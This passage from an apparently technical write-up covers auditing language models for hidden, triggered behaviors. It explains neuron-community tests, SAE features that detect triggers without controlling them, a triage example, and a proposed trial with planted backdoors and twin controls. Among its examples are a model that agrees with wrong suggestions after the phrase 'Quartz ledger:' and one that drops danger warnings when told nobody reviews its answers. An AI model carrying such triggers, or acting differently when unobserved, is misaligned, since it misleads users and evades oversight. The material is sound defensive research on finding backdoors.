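| Fake phrases have a much smaller effect | any strange text would disturb the model | the model reacts to oddness in general |
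| Switching the units off stops the behavior | the units only accompany the behavior | the units detect the trigger without controlling the behavior, or other units compensate |
| Switching the units on produces the behavior | the units matter only as part of normal processing | the behavior needs other units too |
| The clean model doesn't show the behavior | an ordinary reaction to the prompt | both models learned it, which may be harmless |

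Sometimes a block of near misses suggests what the behavior is but not what triggers it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that works without knowing the trigger. The model is finetuned on open examples of the suspected behavior, but only a small random part of the trainable parameters is updated. A model that already has the behavior learns to show it more fully under this restriction than a control does.

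In one test, Kane and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes writes that it ran code it can't run. Updating 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the effect of updating all of them. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an earlier search of the model hadn't found, updating 5% produced none of the effect. They haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

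### Testing groups of neurons on ten million prompts

The fullest example of causal testing is *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026). Shilov, Fel and colleagues looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that work together on many prompts, without deciding in advance what the groups should do.

They first scored every neuron on 10 million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. Each score was the absolute value of the neuron's activation times its gradient, where the gradient was taken of the log probability of the model's most likely next token. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of 30 layers, or 150 per prompt. The result is like an activation matrix, with a row for each prompt, a column for each of the 430,080 neurons, and 150 ones in each row.

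Next, they built a graph that joins two neurons if both appear on the lists of at least five prompts and the number of shared prompts has a z-score of at least 8. The z-score measures how far that number exceeds the number expected by chance, given how often each neuron appears. Without the z-score threshold, neurons that appear on many lists would connect to everything.

The Leiden algorithm then divided the graph into communities, groups of neurons strongly connected to each other. Shilov and colleagues ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and pooled the results. They removed 17 "always on" neurons, which appeared on the lists of more than 20% of prompts, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

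They tested the communities on another ten million prompts by setting neurons to zero and measuring the change in the model's next-token probabilities. Their measure is the KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. For a given prompt and set of layers, a community has to pass three tests:

- **Necessity:** switching off the community changes the prediction by at least 0.7.
- **Layer necessity:** switching off all neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, also changes it by at least 0.7.
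- **Sufficiency:** switching off all neurons in those layers, except the community and the always-on ones, changes it by at most 0.2.

The layer test is there because some layers hardly matter on some prompts, and almost any group of neurons in such a layer would look sufficient.

One community consists of six neurons in six layers and makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", switching off these six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while switching off six random neurons usually had almost no effect. When the researchers kept the six neurons plus four always-on neurons and switched off the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053.

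The six neurons are also partly redundant. With the other neurons in those layers off, removing any one of the six left the divergence at 0.06 to 0.07. Removing the two most important raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. An auditor who tested the units of a block one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that none of them matters. But some groups depend on a single neuron. In a community that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

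Communities passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the held-out prompts, and in at least four layers on 8.7%. In a smaller run with a million prompts, coverage was 9.9%, and it fell to 2.9% when the researchers shuffled neurons between communities. These explanations are partial because a community accounts only for what certain layers contribute to the prediction. The most frequent function was completing common phrases, which accounted for 42.3% of the communities the researchers classified.

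In the smaller run, Shilov and colleagues also ranked neurons by activation alone, without the gradient. Coverage fell to 2.7%, about the same as for shuffled groups, and standardizing the activations didn't help. Biclusters found in raw activations may therefore identify prompts well but contain few of the units that determine the output.

Unlike biclustering, this method first groups the neurons into communities, then attaches prompts to each community by testing which ones it affects. A pair of neurons has to stand out across all ten million prompts before any grouping begins, so rare triggers are hard to find.

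The minimum count excludes any trigger that occurs on fewer than five prompts, and the z-score is usually stricter. An average neuron appears on the lists of about 3,500 prompts, so two such neurons share about 1.2 prompts by chance and must share about 10 to reach a z-score of 8. If each neuron appears on the lists of 1% of prompts, the two share 1,000 by chance and must share about 1,250 to reach the same score, so a trigger that acts through them would have to occur on around 250 prompts.

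If the federal-affiliation trigger occurs in 1 in 20,000 prompts, as assumed earlier, ten million prompts would contain 500 triggered ones, which is enough. A secret phrase would probably not occur at all. A biclustering search seeded from one triggered prompt needs only a few others, because it doesn't evaluate each pair of units separately. The auditor can then apply the tests of Shilov and colleagues to the units the search finds. These tests cover only the next token, so for a behavior that starts late in the answer, the auditor should measure the change over the whole answer.

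### Units that detect a trigger but don't control the behavior

*LLM Forensics* directly measures the difference between detection and control, using Gaperon models with Latin triggers for French and German. The researchers trained SAEs on attention head outputs, MLP block outputs and the residual stream, then looked for features that fire on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or pretraining text. The translation requests are an important comparison because they make the model write the same language without the trigger.

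The table gives the best results for layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, using SAEs whose training data contained extra examples of the triggers. "Switched on" is the share of clean prompts that the model continued in the target language after the researchers amplified a feature. "Switched off" is how much the share of triggered prompts continued in the target language fell after they removed up to ten features. The figures in a row can come from different SAEs.

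| Trigger and source of features | Detection (F1) | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French, MLP | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French, residual stream | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| German, attention | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| German, MLP | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| German, residual stream | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

Perfect detection therefore provides almost no evidence about control. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) draws a similar distinction between features that respond to the input and features that affect the output.

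The German results also show why the auditor should switch units both off and on. Removing the residual-stream features stopped the German trigger from working, but amplifying them never produced German. The researchers suggest that the model saw too little German in training for a single feature to elicit German.

Switching a feature on can mislead in the opposite direction, by producing the behavior even if the trigger doesn't use that feature. When the SAEs' training data contained no triggers, as in a blind audit, the researchers still found features that made the model write French on 91% of clean prompts and German on 93%. But these may be ordinary language features. The researchers couldn't check by switching them off, because replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction had already reduced the trigger's success rate to 16% for French and 0% for German. They count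 a switching-off test as valid only if the behavior still occurs at least half the time after reconstruction, and auditors who use SAE features should apply the same rule.

High attribution scores can't replace these tests either. In the last layer, three features each ranked among the 20 most influential by attribution on 68% to 92% of French-triggered prompts. With all three removed, the model still wrote French about as often (77%, compared with 71% before). Those features reflect a choice of language that the model has already made.

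A block that only detects the trigger is still useful in an audit, because it leads the auditor to the triggered prompts, and the matched pairs then show whether the behavior exists. Whether the block also controls the behavior matters for repairing the model. If the outputs differ within the matched pairs but switching off the block's units has no effect, the auditor has found a hidden behavior but still has to find the units that produce it.

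### A triage example

Suppose a search of 10,000 prompts returns 200 blocks that all pass the significance tests. Reading 20 prompts from each block would mean reading 4,000 in total, so the auditor starts with automated checks. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Blocks left |
|---|---|
| Significant blocks | 200 |
| Remove 30 that match a language | 170 |
| Remove 45 that match a format, prompt length or source | 125 |
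| Remove 95 that match a topic | 30 |
| Remove 22 that are about as strong in a clean model | 8 |
| Put back 4 topic blocks that are missing from the clean model | 12 |
| Set aside 3 whose units don't respond to any proposed feature | 9 |
| Remove 6 with no difference in outputs | 3 |

Language, format and topic explain 170 of the 200 blocks. The auditor still has to compare the topic blocks with the clean model, in case one of them marks a censored subject.

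The units in three of the blocks don't respond to any proposed feature, so the auditor should report those blocks as unexplained. They may be chance correlations, or the auditor may not have thought of the right description.

The nine remaining blocks each get an output test with 100 matched pairs, for a total of 1,800 answers. A Bonferroni correction for nine tests lowers the usual 5% threshold to 0.05/9, or about 0.006. If the feature has no effect, a pair in which only one answer shows the behavior is equally likely to differ in either direction. The probability that eight such pairs all differ in the predicted direction is then 1/256, or about 0.004, which is below the threshold.

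For the six blocks with no difference, finding no cases in 100 pairs makes it unlikely that the behavior occurs on more than about 3% of prompts like those tested. This estimate doesn't apply to tasks that the auditor didn't include.

Suppose the last three blocks correspond to three behaviors. The model adds a disclaimer when it answers medical questions, refuses questions about protests in one country, and agrees with wrong suggestions after the phrase "Quartz ledger:". The clean model does none of these. If the developer has documented the disclaimers, they are conditional but not hidden. The other two behaviors are findings, and the auditor can now switch the units in their blocks off and on to see which units control each behavior.

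### A fair trial of the whole method

Nobody appears to have tested this full sequence, from activation matrix to confirmed behavior, on a language model. A test would need models with planted behaviors, each paired with a control trained from the same original model in the same way, except for the behavior. The control's training data should also include the trigger, but with normal answers. Kane and colleagues built controls of this kind. One of their models omits warnings about danger when the system prompt says that nobody reviews the answers, while its control always includes the warnings.

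Planting each of twelve behaviors in three ways would make 36 models and 36 twins. The behaviors should cover secret phrases, triggers that depend on meaning, triggers with two conditions, and censored topics.

The method used to plant a behavior greatly affects how easily tools can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven techniques to train three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts, into 61 small models. They matched how often the models showed each quirk, but tools for finding the quirks varied widely in their success. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training data instead of adding them afterwards. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that measures of how realistic a planted behavior is correlate with how easy it is to audit.

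Before the trial, the organizers should check that each planted behavior works. Kane and colleagues decided in advance to use a model only if it showed the behavior on more than half of its trigger prompts and at least 20 percentage points more often than the control. Only 7 of 13 models from an existing benchmark passed.

A few weak backdoors should stay in the trial as a separate group, because a detector that works on strong backdoors can fail on weak ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes four detectors that perfectly separated clean from backdoored language models in one round of a US government program. On models whose triggers worked less reliably, the worst of the four did no better than guessing.

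That program also offers a way to keep auditors from tuning their methods to the test models. Its organizers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and ran each team's software, without internet access, on models the team had not seen. Similarly, the auditors in this trial could use four of the twelve behaviors to choose their settings, then fix the software, thresholds and stopping rule before testing the other eight, which account for 24 models and 24 twins.

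Each model should get corpora of 10,000 prompts that contain 0, 5, 20 or 80 triggered prompts. Without this variation, a failure could mean either that the search missed the block or that the corpus had none. If a trigger has near misses, the corpus with no triggered prompts should include them.

Biclustering also has to beat simpler methods given the same time. These should include k-means on the same matrix, ranking prompts by the model's total difference from a reference model, and an auditor who can only chat with the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly measures a tool by how much better the same investigator does with it than without it.

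The trial should score the search separately from the auditor. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI investigator various tools for finding planted behaviors in 56 models. Tools that produced accurate evidence when tested alone often didn't help the investigator, because it used them too little, confused noise with signal or failed to turn evidence into a hypothesis. SAEs helped little on any type of model. The trial should record whether the trigger's block is among the top 20 candidates, whether the auditor names the trigger, and whether the auditor names the behavior. The auditor shouldn't know which models are twins.

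Even 24 pairs would leave considerable uncertainty. If the method finds the hidden behavior in 18 of the 24 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 55% to 88%. If it raises no false alarms on the 24 twins, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 12%. The real uncertainty is larger, because three models with the same behavior aren't independent.

A hit on a twin may be a real behavior. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often develop "natural trojans", vulnerabilities that come from misleading shortcuts in the training data. These hits should go through the same output tests, and the trial should count confirmed behaviors separately from false alarms.

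*Would this change your answer?* notes that success on planted behaviors may not carry over to natural ones, so the trial should include a few natural behaviors too. One candidate is the apparent distress that Gemma3-27b-it expresses after several turns of conversation. Kane and colleagues used Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct as controls because neither shows this behavior, although they are different models rather than true twins.
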